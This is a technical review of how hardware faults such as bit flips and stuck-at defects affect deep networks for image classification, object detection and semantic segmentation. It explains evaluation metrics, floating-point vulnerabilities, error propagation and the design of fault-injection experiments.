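# Reliability of Deep Learning in Image Classification, Object Detection and Segmentation

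## The three tasks, the faults and the outcomes

Deep neural networks process camera images in cars, robots and clinics, and most of them do one of three tasks. Image classification gives the whole image one label. Object detection finds individual objects and draws a box around each, and semantic segmentation labels every pixel. Reliability researchers study how these outputs change when there is a fault in the chip that runs the network or a problem with the image it receives. Most of their work has been on classifiers, although a car depends on detection and segmentation networks to avoid pedestrians.

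### One street, three answers

A single frame from a dashboard camera might show a wet city street, two parked cars, a van ahead and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 driving videos, with frames labelled for all three tasks, so it gives a fair idea of what each kind of network would return for such a frame.

A classifier trained on BDD100K's whole-image tags scores each of six weather conditions and returns the one with the highest score, here "rainy". A detector returns a list whose length depends on the scene. Each entry holds one of the dataset's ten object categories, the coordinates of a box and a confidence between 0 and 1, so this street should produce four entries. A segmentation network returns a map that assigns each pixel one of 40 classes. For a 720p frame, which has 1,280 × 720 pixels, that makes 921,600 labels.

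The weather label cannot record the pedestrian. The detector lists the pedestrian as one entry, and the segmentation map marks a patch of pixels as "person" without showing whether the patch is one person or two standing close together.

### Scores for a healthy network

A classifier's accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. Detection needs a rule for which boxes count as correct, because a predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the van measures 100 by 50 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At the common threshold of 0.5, the predicted box is a true positive. If the IoU were below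 the threshold, the box would be a false positive, and the van, left without a match, would also count as a false negative.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a test set contains five pedestrians and the detector draws four boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5.

Both numbers depend on how confident a box must be to count. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing one cut-off by using all of them. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation, which sorts the boxes of one class from most to least confident, computes precision and recall after each box, and takes the area under the resulting curve. For example, if the four boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the third is wrong, precision is 1, 1, 0.67 and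 0.75 after each box, while recall is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The standard calculation smooths the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision at that level or beyond. Precision is therefore 1 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.75 up to 0.6, and 0 after that, because the detector never reaches a higher recall. The area is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. If the same detector has an AP of 0.75 on cars, its mean AP (mAP) over the two classes is 0.65.

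Two versions of this score are in common use, and Intel's *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) computes both. The older one, from the PASCAL VOC competition, uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The one from the COCO benchmark averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced van box counts in full under the PASCAL VOC version but passes only four of the ten COCO thresholds. Both versions rank boxes by confidence, so even many false boxes barely lower the score if their confidence is low.

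Segmentation applies the same ratio to pixels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define the IoU of a class as TP / (TP + FP + FN). Here TP counts the pixels of that class that the network labels correctly, FP counts those it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN counts those of the class that it labels as something else, all added up over the whole test set. In a toy image of 1,000 pixels, 900 are road and 100 are pedestrian. The network gets 80 pedestrian pixels right, mistakes the other 20 for road, and mistakes 10 road pixels for pedestrian. The pedestrian IoU is 80 / (80 + 10 + 20) = 0.73 and the road IoU is 890 / (890 + 20 + 10) = 0.97. Their average, the mean IoU (mIoU), is 0.85. Pixel accuracy would be 97 percent, even though the network missed a fifth of the pedestrian pixels. The mIoU reflects that error more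 clearly, although large objects still dominate the pixel totals within each class.

### Accuracy and resilience

These scores all measure accuracy, which is how often the output of a network without faults matches the ground truth. Resilience concerns how far a disturbance moves the output from what the same network gives for the same image when nothing is wrong, which engineers call the fault-free or golden output.

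Accuracy and resilience to faults don't always go together. The image tagger that Yu and colleagues trained got weather and scene type right only about 50 to 60 percent of the time, even without faults. If it labels the wet street "snowy" and a flipped bit doesn't change that label, the network is wrong but fully resilient to that fault. A highly accurate network can also be fragile. Measuring the drop in accuracy or mAP under faults mixes the two quantities, because a fault that makes the result for one image wrong and happens to correct another leaves the total unchanged.

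### Bad images and bad hardware

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a review of 220 articles, divides faults into those in the input data, the software and the hardware. Software bugs are not considered here. A broken sensor, noise, bad weather or an attacker who deliberately changes pixels can alter the input image. Standard sets of "common corruptions" imitate the noise and weather. The chip still processes an altered image correctly, whereas a hardware fault causes errors in the arithmetic even though the image is intact.

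Some hardware faults are transient. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging frees electric charge in the silicon. The charge collects at a transistor and flips the stored state without damaging the chip. Such particles are sparse. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) puts the flux at sea level at 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, low enough that two corruptions in one run of a program are improbable. This is the main justification for injecting one transient fault at a time.

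How often a network suffers a flip is less certain. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, quote a 10 percent chance per month of at least one flip in a typical network of more than 10 million parameters. They also quote a rate per bit for SRAM, the fast memory on a chip, which works out to roughly one flip a month for 10 million 32-bit parameters, about ten times the first estimate. At the lower rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars would still have about 10,000 flips a month if nothing protected the memory.

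Other faults are permanent. Some chips leave the factory with defects that testing missed, some weak chips pass the tests but fail within weeks or months, and others wear out with age. A design bug can affect a whole batch. Vavelidou and colleagues report that operators of very large data centres find defects that silently corrupt results in about one device per thousand.

The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, which *LLM-PRISM* (2026) defines as a point in the circuit that stays at 0 or 1 whatever the input. Real defects often have less regular effects. Vavelidou and colleagues tested over 3,000 suspect or known-defective servers at Google and found errors in 100. Of the defective servers they analysed, only one repeated its error when they tested a single instruction by itself. The others needed longer sequences of instructions to reproduce their errors, in some cases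 a full program. These servers used general-purpose processors, and AI accelerators may not fail in the same way. But a weight bit stuck at 1 corrupts every image identically, so experiments of that kind probably make permanent faults look more regular than they are.

A fault's effect also depends on where it lands. A weight fault corrupts a stored parameter that the network learned in training. A neuron fault corrupts an intermediate value that the network computes for one image and then discards. A flipped neuron bit is therefore gone by the next frame, but a flipped weight bit stays until the system reloads the weights, so a momentary particle strike can act like lasting damage. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) treat weight faults as permanent because flips build up in read-only weights. Qutub and colleagues instead treat a transient fault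 of either kind as lasting for only one image.

Researchers disagree about how much faults in a network's weights matter in practice. Many memories carry an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a flip, and the 2024 review left out studies that dealt only with weights in such memories. Ruospo and colleagues argue that weight faults still matter, because the codes need circuitry and power that a cheap embedded device may not be able to spare, and because they fail when several bits flip together.

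### One stored number

The damage from a flip depends mostly on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 mantissa bits that form a fraction *f* between 0 and 1. Its value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *f*).

For 0.5, the sign is 0, the fraction is 0 and *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 128 to *E*, making it 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead adds only 2^−24 to the value, about 6 × 10^−8.

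| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit (0 to 1) | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit (0 to 1) | about 0.50000006 |

Exactly one of the 32 possible flips produces an enormous number. The others change the value modestly or shrink it towards zero, which usually has little effect on a network that adds up thousands of terms. For 64-bit numbers, *Relative error due to a single bit-flip in floating-point arithmetic* (2013) reports a chance of over 50 percent that a flip changes the value by less than one part in a million.

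The one bad flip can happen in almost any weight, though, because every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and trained weights usually lie well inside that range. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) reported experimental results consistent with this in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. In classifiers, flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were more likely to corrupt the result than flips from 1 to 0.

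The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity. For 1.0, *E* is 127, or 01111111, so the flip sets all eight exponent bits to one. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and, if the fraction is not zero, for "not a number" (NaN). A program can recognise these values as invalid, whereas 1.7 × 10^38 is a legitimate number.

### From a flip to an outcome

A fault is masked if it doesn't change the output, for example because the next step multiplies the wrong value by zero or because nothing uses that value. A fault that isn't masked causes either a detectable uncorrectable error (DUE), typically a crash, or silent data corruption (SDC). In SDC, the program finishes normally but produces a wrong result without any error signal.

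*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) describes both in one device.

The experiment exposed a small AI accelerator to electromagnetic pulses while it ran ResNet-50, an image classifier. The host computer could detect when the device hung or raised a runtime error. In the silent cases, the software returned an ordinary-looking result, and the host could not detect the error without a correct result for comparison.

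Studies define DUEs differently. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues count crashes and hangs. Qutub and colleagues count every image for which an infinity or a NaN appears, though a real system would detect these values only if it checks for them.

Much silent data corruption (SDC) is harmless, such as a drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.89. An SDC is critical if it is large enough to count as a failure of the task, which each study must define. Li and colleagues use four criteria for classifiers. SDC-1 means that the top label changed, and SDC-5 means that the new top label was not among the original top five. SDC-10% and SDC-20% mean that the confidence in the top label changed by more than 10% or 20%. They give the example of a car's classifier labelling a truck as a bird. Ruospo and colleagues use a broader definition than SDC-1, calling a fault unsafe if the top label changes or its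 confidence changes by more than 5%. If a fault lowers the confidence in the label "truck" from 0.90 to 0.83 but leaves it as the top label, it is unsafe by their definition but not critical under SDC-1.

Detectors leave more room for disagreement about what counts as a failure. Qutub and colleagues show a street scene in which a single flipped neuron bit made the detector YOLOv3 report several nonexistent objects directly in front of the car. In another scene, one flip erased everything the detector Faster R-CNN had found. Any sensible rule would catch both faults, but rules can disagree if a fault deletes the box around a pedestrian and draws a new "pedestrian" box on empty road. Ruospo and colleagues compare the number of boxes, their labels and the position of the top-ranked box, so this fault can pass as safe if another object ranks first. Qutub and colleagues count false and missed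 detections in each image, so their rule flags it.

Segmentation can hardly be assessed without some tolerance for changed labels. A frame has 921,600 labels, and a change to just one, such as that of a pixel at the edge of a cloud, is silent corruption in the literal sense.

Differences like these make it hard to compare published failure rates. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note that most papers on bit flips concern classification and very few concern semantic segmentation, and that the analytical methods devised for classifiers do not carry over easily to segmentation. Ruospo and colleagues argue that every network needs its own analysis, because even updating the weights could change the result.

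The first question is whether the tasks really differ in resilience or only appear to because failure is judged by different rules. The second is whether a finding about a classifier still holds when engineers reuse its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, in a detector or a segmentation network. The third is which measurements, such as changed labels, lost boxes or a drop in mIoU, track the harm that results when a car brakes too late or a clinician relies on the wrong outline.

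## Why the same fault can have different effects in each task

Classifiers, detectors and segmentation networks often share a backbone, so one flipped bit can corrupt the same feature in all three. But each network turns features into an output in its own way, so the same error can have a different effect in each.

Suppose a bit flip corrupts one number in a feature map, a grid of values that records how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. The next convolutional layer typically computes each value from a 3 × 3 patch of that grid, so the wrong number is used to compute nine values in each of the layer's maps, or 2,304 values if the layer has 256 maps. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows this spread in a small digit classifier, where a fault in one early weight distorts the feature maps of later layers.

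### One choice in a classifier

Before their final layer, many classifiers average each feature map to a single number, a step called pooling. In ResNet-50 the last maps usually measure 7 × 7, so pooling divides an error in one value by 49. The final layer combines the averages into one score per class, and the network returns the class with the highest score.

The error changes the label only if another class ends up with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If "truck" scores 8 and "car" scores 5, the margin is 3. A fault can lower one score and raise the other, so the label is certain to stay the same only if the margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. *Lock-in EP* (2026), a paper on oscillator-based hardware, proves this rule. In the example, the label cannot change if every score moves by less than 1.5.

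In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) trained classifiers with a loss function that requires a wider margin. On small images of clothing, their network with 4-bit weights was about 15 percent more accurate than a conventionally trained one when 1 percent of the weight bits flipped. They also report that an earlier attempt to widen the margins of hidden neurons failed. Their explanation is that a disturbed neuron matters only if its effect reaches the output layer and changes the winning class.

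Neither pooling nor a wide margin helps much against a flip in the top exponent bit, because dividing 1.7 × 10^38 by 49 still leaves a number far larger than any ordinary score.

### Several linked choices in a detector

One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 and RetinaNet predict boxes directly at thousands of positions. They discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. They then apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

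A corrupted feature can do damage at each of these steps. YOLOv3 predicts the logarithm of a box's width relative to a template, so an error of +1 makes the box 2.7 times as wide, and an error of −10 shrinks it to almost nothing. This would explain the zero-width and picture-filling boxes that Qutub and colleagues observed. At the threshold, a small error can remove or add a detection if the confidence is close to the cutoff. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian at 0.52 is missed if the confidence falls by 0.03, and a patch of empty road at 0.48 is reported as an object if it rises by as much.

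Suppression can also delete a box that the fault did not affect. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) describes how suppression can remove a predicted box that is guaranteed to contain the object, if a neighbouring box overlaps it heavily and has equal or higher confidence. Limiting the error in each candidate box therefore doesn't limit the error in the final list.

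Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN have an extra round of selection. As *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes it, the first stage ranks template boxes, keeps roughly the best 6,000, adjusts their coordinates and suppresses overlaps. A second network then scores and adjusts each surviving region, and the detector suppresses overlaps again within each class.

The way a detector scores and selects candidates may change the kind of mistake a fault causes. The one-stage detectors YOLOv3 and RetinaNet compute each confidence separately from the absolute size of a score, so a fault that adds a large number to the scores at many positions pushes all those candidates over the threshold. Faster R-CNN keeps a limited number of top-ranked regions, and its second stage divides probability among the object classes and "background". Adding the same amount to all the scores therefore changes neither the ranking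 nor the probabilities. However, corrupted candidates can take the top places and displace real objects. These differences are one possible explanation for why the faults injected by Qutub and colleagues gave the one-stage detectors many false boxes but mostly made Faster R-CNN miss real objects.

### A choice at every pixel

A typical segmentation network shrinks the image into coarse feature maps and then enlarges (upsamples) them to full resolution. Many designs add skip connections, which copy detailed early maps directly to later layers. Finally, the network picks the highest-scoring class separately at each pixel.

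The size of the damaged area depends on where the fault occurs. In a feature map at one thirty-second of the image's width and height, each cell corresponds to 1,024 pixels. Upsampling can spread an error in one cell over at least that many pixels, whereas an error just before the output may affect only a few. Skip connections also give errors from early layers a short route to the output. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues give this as one reason why weight faults in the first half of their U-Net for driving scenes did more harm than those in the second half.

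A fault in a single bias can affect the whole frame. The last layer of this U-Net has six biases, one per class, and adds each to its class's score at every pixel. All six are smaller than 1 in magnitude, so a flip in the top exponent bit makes any of them enormous. A positive bias then makes its class win everywhere, and a negative one keeps its class from winning at all. The researchers could therefore calculate the damage from the share of pixels that each class normally receives. The calculated share of changed pixels ranged from 0 to 83.73 percent and averaged 37.29 percent over the six biases, close to the measured 34 percent.

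### How the failure rule creates differences

The number of decisions in the output can make one task look more fragile even if each decision is equally reliable. Suppose a fault changes each decision with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a study counts a failure whenever any of *N* decisions changes. The chance of a failure is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance that at least one output changes is 0.01 percent for a classifier's single label and about 1 percent for a list of 100 boxes. For the 2,097,152 pixels of a 2048 × 1024 image, it is almost 100 percent, since the chance that no pixel changes is about 1 in 10^91. On average, only 210 pixels change, which is 0.01 percent of the image. If a failure were defined as a change in at least 1 percent of the pixels, or about 21,000, the same segmentation network would practically never fail.

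Treating pixel errors as independent is only an illustration, because the errors from a single fault tend to occur together, as they do in a patch below one coarse cell or across a frame with a corrupted bias. The table keeps *p* at 0.0001 and changes only how many pixels flip together, so every row has the same average of 210 changed pixels per frame over all frames.

| Pixels that flip together | Frames with any change | Average changed pixels in those frames |
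|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | almost 100% | 210 |
| 1,024 (one coarse cell) | 18.5% | about 1,130 |
| 2,097,152 (whole image) | 0.01% | 2,097,152 |

Correlation between pixel errors therefore makes failures rarer but larger. Scattered single-pixel errors may be harmless to a car, while a solid patch of 1,024 wrong pixels could mean a missed pedestrian, yet the average number of changed pixels can be the same in both cases. In practice, some pixels also change class more easily than others. Those on the border between two classes usually have narrow margins, so small errors should change them first.

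Published rules for what counts as an error vary in this way. Qutub and colleagues count a change in any box as an error, but allow a box to shift somewhat. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues count a class change at any pixel as an error, because that definition is unambiguous.

### Theories of error propagation

Mathematical work on fault propagation mostly concerns the size of the numerical error before any of these decisions. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived a worst-case limit. Suppose one neuron in layer *l* of an *L*-layer network transmits an arbitrary value no larger than *C*. If each later layer has *N* neurons, no weight exceeds *w*, and *K* is the steepest slope of the activation function (the function that each neuron applies to its summed input), their formula simplifies to

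output error ≤ *C* × *w* × (*K* × *N* × *w*)^(*L* − *l*).

With *K* = 0.25, *N* = 100 and *w* = 0.1, the limit grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer, or about 98 over five layers. If *C* has no limit, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. The worst case is rare because it requires the largest weights and the errors to align. But the companion paper *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) reports that the error also grows exponentially with depth in average cases.

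Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculated the average instead. In their March 2026 analysis, every stored bit flips independently with probability *p*. For a neuron that multiplies inputs *x* by *B*-bit integer weights and adds the results, the expected squared error is approximately

*p* × (4^*B* − 1)/3 × (sum of the squared inputs)

when *p* is small. The middle factor is 21,845 for 8-bit weights and 85 for 4-bit weights, which seems to favour low precision strongly. However, these errors are in integer steps. If both formats cover the same range of real weights, an 8-bit step is one-sixteenth the size of a 4-bit step, so its squared error shrinks by 256, and 21,845/256 is again about 85. The advantage almost vanishes. Yayla and Kumar likewise warn that using fewer bits in such formats does not necessarily make a network more tolerant.

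Floating-point numbers are more vulnerable to bit flips because of their exponent bits. In Bacellar and colleagues' tests on small networks, 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions fell to chance accuracy at about one flip per 100,000 bits, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about one per 1,000. Integer formats have a rarer weakness because all the weights in a layer often share one scale factor, and a flip in that factor distorts the whole layer.

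For depth, the same analysis assumes that each layer multiplies the squared error from the previous layer by *λ*² and adds new error *ν* from its own faults. After *L* layers, the total is

*ν* × (1 − *λ*^(2*L*)) / (1 − *λ*²).

If *λ*² is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2*ν*, but if *λ*² is 2, it reaches 1,023*ν* after ten layers. Deeper networks did lose accuracy sooner in the tests, but a larger network also stores more bits, so it suffers more flips at a fixed rate per bit. In a similar test of width on handwritten digits, a rate of one flip per 100,000 bits means roughly 260 flips in the widest network and 16 in the narrowest. Injecting exactly one fault removes this effect, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which larger networks with more layers were more robust.

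Bounded activations limit the error more directly. The common ReLU function turns negative values into zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so a large positive error passes through. A step function outputs only 0 or 1, so even a large error has no effect unless it moves the input across the threshold. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* similarly inserts layers into existing networks to restrict values to an expected range. *DeepDyve* (2020) reports deliberate fault attacks on an 8-bit classifier in which the largest activations stayed within the normal range in every failure, so a range check would have missed them all.

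Bacellar and colleagues tested image classification, keyword spotting and anomaly detection, but not object detection or segmentation. They note that real hardware faults can be correlated, which their formulas leave out.

### From numerical error to a wrong decision

Expected squared error predicts task failure poorly, particularly for floating-point numbers. If the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 flips once in a billion readings, the expected squared error is about 3 × 10^67, even though the other 999,999,999 readings are correct. The average reflects the size of the rare error and gives almost no information about how often the output changes.

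The effect of an error also depends on its direction. Adding 1,000 to every class score in a classifier, or at a pixel of a segmentation map, leaves the label unchanged, but changing one class's score by 0.01 can alter the label if two classes are nearly tied. In a one-stage detector, adding 1,000 to every confidence score before the detector converts them to values between 0 and 1 makes every candidate pass the threshold.

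Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, use a formula that includes this missing information. For a classifier with one rival class, it limits the chance of a changed label to

*σ*² × *s*² / *m*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of the error in a feature, *s* is how strongly that feature affects the gap between the two scores, and *m* is the gap itself. With *σ*² = 0.01 and *s* = 2, the limit is 0.25 percent for a margin of 4 but 16 percent for a margin of 0.5. When the researchers compared quick ways of finding a classifier's most vulnerable feature maps, methods based on sensitivity generally matched the results of fault injection better than methods based on the size of the activations. The formula relies on slopes measured at the fault-free values, so it suits small errors better than exponent flips. A detector would need an equivalent for thresholds and suppression, and a segmentation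 network would need one that accounts for correlation between pixels.

These arguments lead to several predictions that fault-injection experiments can test:

- Scoring the same runs by the share of changed decisions, rather than by any change, should greatly narrow the gap between classifiers and segmentation networks. Any gap that remains is better evidence of a real difference in resilience.
- Small errors should mostly change images, boxes and pixels that were already close to a decision boundary. Flips in the top exponent bit should change confident decisions as well.
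- On a shared backbone, a one-stage output should gain more false boxes than a two-stage output under the same faults.
- Wrong pixels should form patches when the fault is in a coarse layer and cover whole classes when it is in a final bias.
- Moving from floating-point to integer weights should help all three tasks much more than moving from 8-bit to 4-bit integers. Range limits should prevent many floating-point failures but fewer integer ones.

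## Fault injection in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on how neural networks respond to hardware faults comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately corrupt a value and check whether the output changes. They usually do this in software and on an image classifier, because the experiment is easy to repeat and a single label is easy to compare. Tests on hardware are needed to show how closely these faults resemble real ones.

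### One injection, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to measure how a classifier responds to flipped bits in its weights. One trial has six steps:

1. Run the network without a fault on every test image and save the labels. Later trials can reuse them.
2. Pick a location at random, meaning a layer, a weight and a bit.
3. Flip that bit.
4. Run the same images again.
5. Compare each new label with the saved one, and record any crash or invalid number separately.
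6. Restore the original weight, so that the next trial starts from a healthy network.

Injecting a neuron fault requires a different tool, because the neuron's output value doesn't exist until the network processes an image. The tool has to flip a bit in one layer's output during the run and let the later layers continue from the altered values.

The method used to choose where to inject a fault affects the result. In ResNet-20, a small classifier, the first layer has 432 weights and the largest layers have 36,864 each. Picking a layer at random and then a weight within it makes each weight in the first layer 85 times as likely to be picked as one in the largest layers. Picking from all weights with equal probability is closer to how random particle strikes would affect memory.

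### How many faults are enough

ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits, and each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which makes 17,174,144 possible faults. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, injected every one of them in 2023 and ran 10,000 images for each. The job took about 37 days. ResNet-50 has more than 90 times as many weights, so researchers normally inject a random sample instead. The usual formula for its size is

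*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))),

where *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* is the margin of error, *t* depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent) and *p* is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. If *p* is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample.

When *N* is very large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and *N* cancels out, so the formula reduces to *t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*². For a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

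| Possible faults | Sample for a 1-point margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,899 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,513 |
| 17,174,144 (ResNet-20) | 9,599 |
| 141,029,376 (MobileNetV2) | 9,603 |
| Unlimited | 9,604 |

A margin of error of one percentage point is loose for classifiers, where often fewer than 1 percent of faults change the label. If the true rate is 0.3 percent, 9,604 injections produce only about 29 failures, and the margin is about 0.11 points, more than a third of the rate. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of the rate would take about 128,000 injections.

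The sample also describes only the network as a whole. For ResNet-20 at 99 percent confidence, it contains 16,625 faults, and only 27 of them fall in the first layer, far too few to rank the layers. Ruospo and colleagues argue that comparing layers and bit positions requires a separate sample for each combination, or 4,885,760 faults for ResNet-20. They cut this to 207,837 by estimating *p* for each bit position from how much a flip changes the weights. Flipping a low mantissa bit barely changes a weight, so its *p* is close to 0 and a few injections are enough. Their exhaustive run confirmed the results of the smaller sample.

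In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) further reduced the number of injections by also grouping values that a bit flip changes by similar amounts. Across convolutional networks and transformers, they needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections for neuron faults and 11.2 times fewer for weight faults.

### How many images are enough

The margin of error from the formula accounts only for the choice of faults. If an engineer injects 9,604 weight faults but runs the same ten images for each, the margin applies to those ten images, and the rate on other images could be quite different. Adding images doesn't make up for injecting few faults, because all the images in one trial share the same corrupted weight.

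In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of test images affects the results of fault injection. They injected 16,640 weight faults into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and ran all 10,000 test images for each fault. The prediction changed for at least one image under 826 of the faults. A random set of 211 images exposed only 496 of these, while 211 images selected for being hard to classify exposed 822. However, random images gave a good estimate of the average failure rate, which hard images overstate.

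Their figures also imply that some faults do much more damage than others. Only 5 percent of the faults changed any prediction, yet 2.46 percent of all predictions changed, so each of those faults changed about half of the predictions on average. But the 211 randomly chosen images did not reveal 330 of these faults, so many of them must affect only a small share of images. An engineer can use the average rate to estimate the chance of a wrong label in the next frame, but also needs to find the faults that rarely show when deciding which weights to protect.

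### The early campaigns

The experiments that shaped the field are from 2017 and 2018. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) tested four classifiers in six number formats. They matched each line of a software simulator to a part of an accelerator chip, then injected 3,000 faults into each latch, a small circuit that holds a value between arithmetic steps. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, AlexNet's top label changed in 0.38 percent of runs.

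They scored the runs by the four criteria described earlier, from SDC-1 to SDC-20%. The criteria gave nearly the same failure rates for the networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a new top label usually came from outside the original top five. The rates differed widely for ConvNet, which has only ten classes, so the choice of criterion can matter even among classifiers.

Li and colleagues also injected faults into the buffers of Eyeriss, an accelerator with a public design. These small memories keep values close to the arithmetic units for reuse. For the classifier NiN, the estimated failure rate from faults in the weight buffers was nearly 1,000 times that from faults in the latches. The buffers hold far more bits than the latches, and the chip reads the same wrong value from them many times.

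*Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measured how many flipped bits a network tolerates before its accuracy falls. It tested five image classifiers and one spoken-digit network, all using fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits before and after the binary point. As a check, it compared the simulated faults with measurements from a real chip running at low voltage, and the two differed by 12 percent on average.

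In every network, accuracy held steady up to some rate of bit flips and then fell steeply. With the same 16-bit format, the highest rate without any loss of accuracy ranged from 4 flips per billion bits for VGG16 to 6,000 per billion for a small digit classifier. Most of this 1,500-fold gap comes from the difference in network size. VGG16's weights take up about 2.2 billion bits and the digit classifier's about 9.6 million, so the limits correspond to roughly 9 and 58 flips in total.

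Reagen and colleagues also found that the activations (neuron values) of the two ImageNet classifiers tolerated fault rates up to 50 times as high as the weights did. They attribute this to convolutional layers applying each weight across the whole image, while each activation feeds into far fewer results.

### Four conclusions and their limits

Researchers who study other tasks usually start from four conclusions about classifiers: most faults are harmless, faults in the high exponent bits cause most of the damage, some layers are more sensitive than others, and lower precision improves reliability.

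Most random faults leave the label unchanged. In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues collected several groups' results, in which 0.1 to 1.6 percent of faults changed a classifier's output. Rahman, Laskar and Li reported in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network* (2024) that 96 to 99 percent of neuron faults did not change the labels of 30 classifiers.

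A high percentage of harmless faults can result from the number format alone. A network that fails every time the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number flips, but tolerates a flip in any other bit, would still survive 31 out of 32 random flips, or about 97 percent.

It is also uncertain how much of this protection carries over to other tasks. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, Li and colleagues found that about 84 percent of faults disappeared before the last layer. ReLU layers removed some, and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area, removed others. Detectors and segmentation networks often contain the same kinds of layers. Most of the errors that reached AlexNet's last layer didn't change which class ranked first, but that protection depends on having only one label to choose.

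The evidence on exponent bits is the most consistent. In the 2017 experiments with floating-point numbers, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the label. Rahman and colleagues injected 1,000 faults at each of the 32 bit positions in four network designs and found that faults in roughly the top five to seven exponent bits caused the most dangerous mistakes.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the value that contains the bit. Bires and colleagues flipped the same bit in 65,536 activations of a small classifier and found that accuracy fell sharply for some ranges of values and hardly at all for others. This can happen because flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but turns 4.0 into almost nothing and 0 into 2.0. That flip is dangerous in almost any trained weight, but activations are often exactly 0 after a ReLU, and they can also be large. In AlexNet's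 first layer they ranged from about −692 to 663. A rule based on bit position is therefore more reliable for weight faults than for neuron faults.

Studies agree that layers differ in their sensitivity to faults but disagree about which ones are sensitive. Reagen and colleagues found that the tolerable fault rate varied by a factor of up to 2,781 between parts of one network. In the 2017 experiments, the first two layers of AlexNet and CaffeNet were the least sensitive, and the retrospective concludes that faults in later layers are more likely to change the label. Rahman and colleagues instead found that faults in the first and last layers led to the most safety-critical mistakes.

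Differences in design explain part of the conflict. AlexNet and CaffeNet follow their first two layers with a normalisation step that divides each value by an amount based on its neighbours, which shrinks a huge error. NiN has no such step, and its layers were about equally sensitive. Chance may also play a part, since if 2 percent of faults change the label, 1,000 faults per layer produce only about 20 changed labels. An engineer can expect some layers of a new network to need more protection than others, but can't use AlexNet's results to tell which ones.

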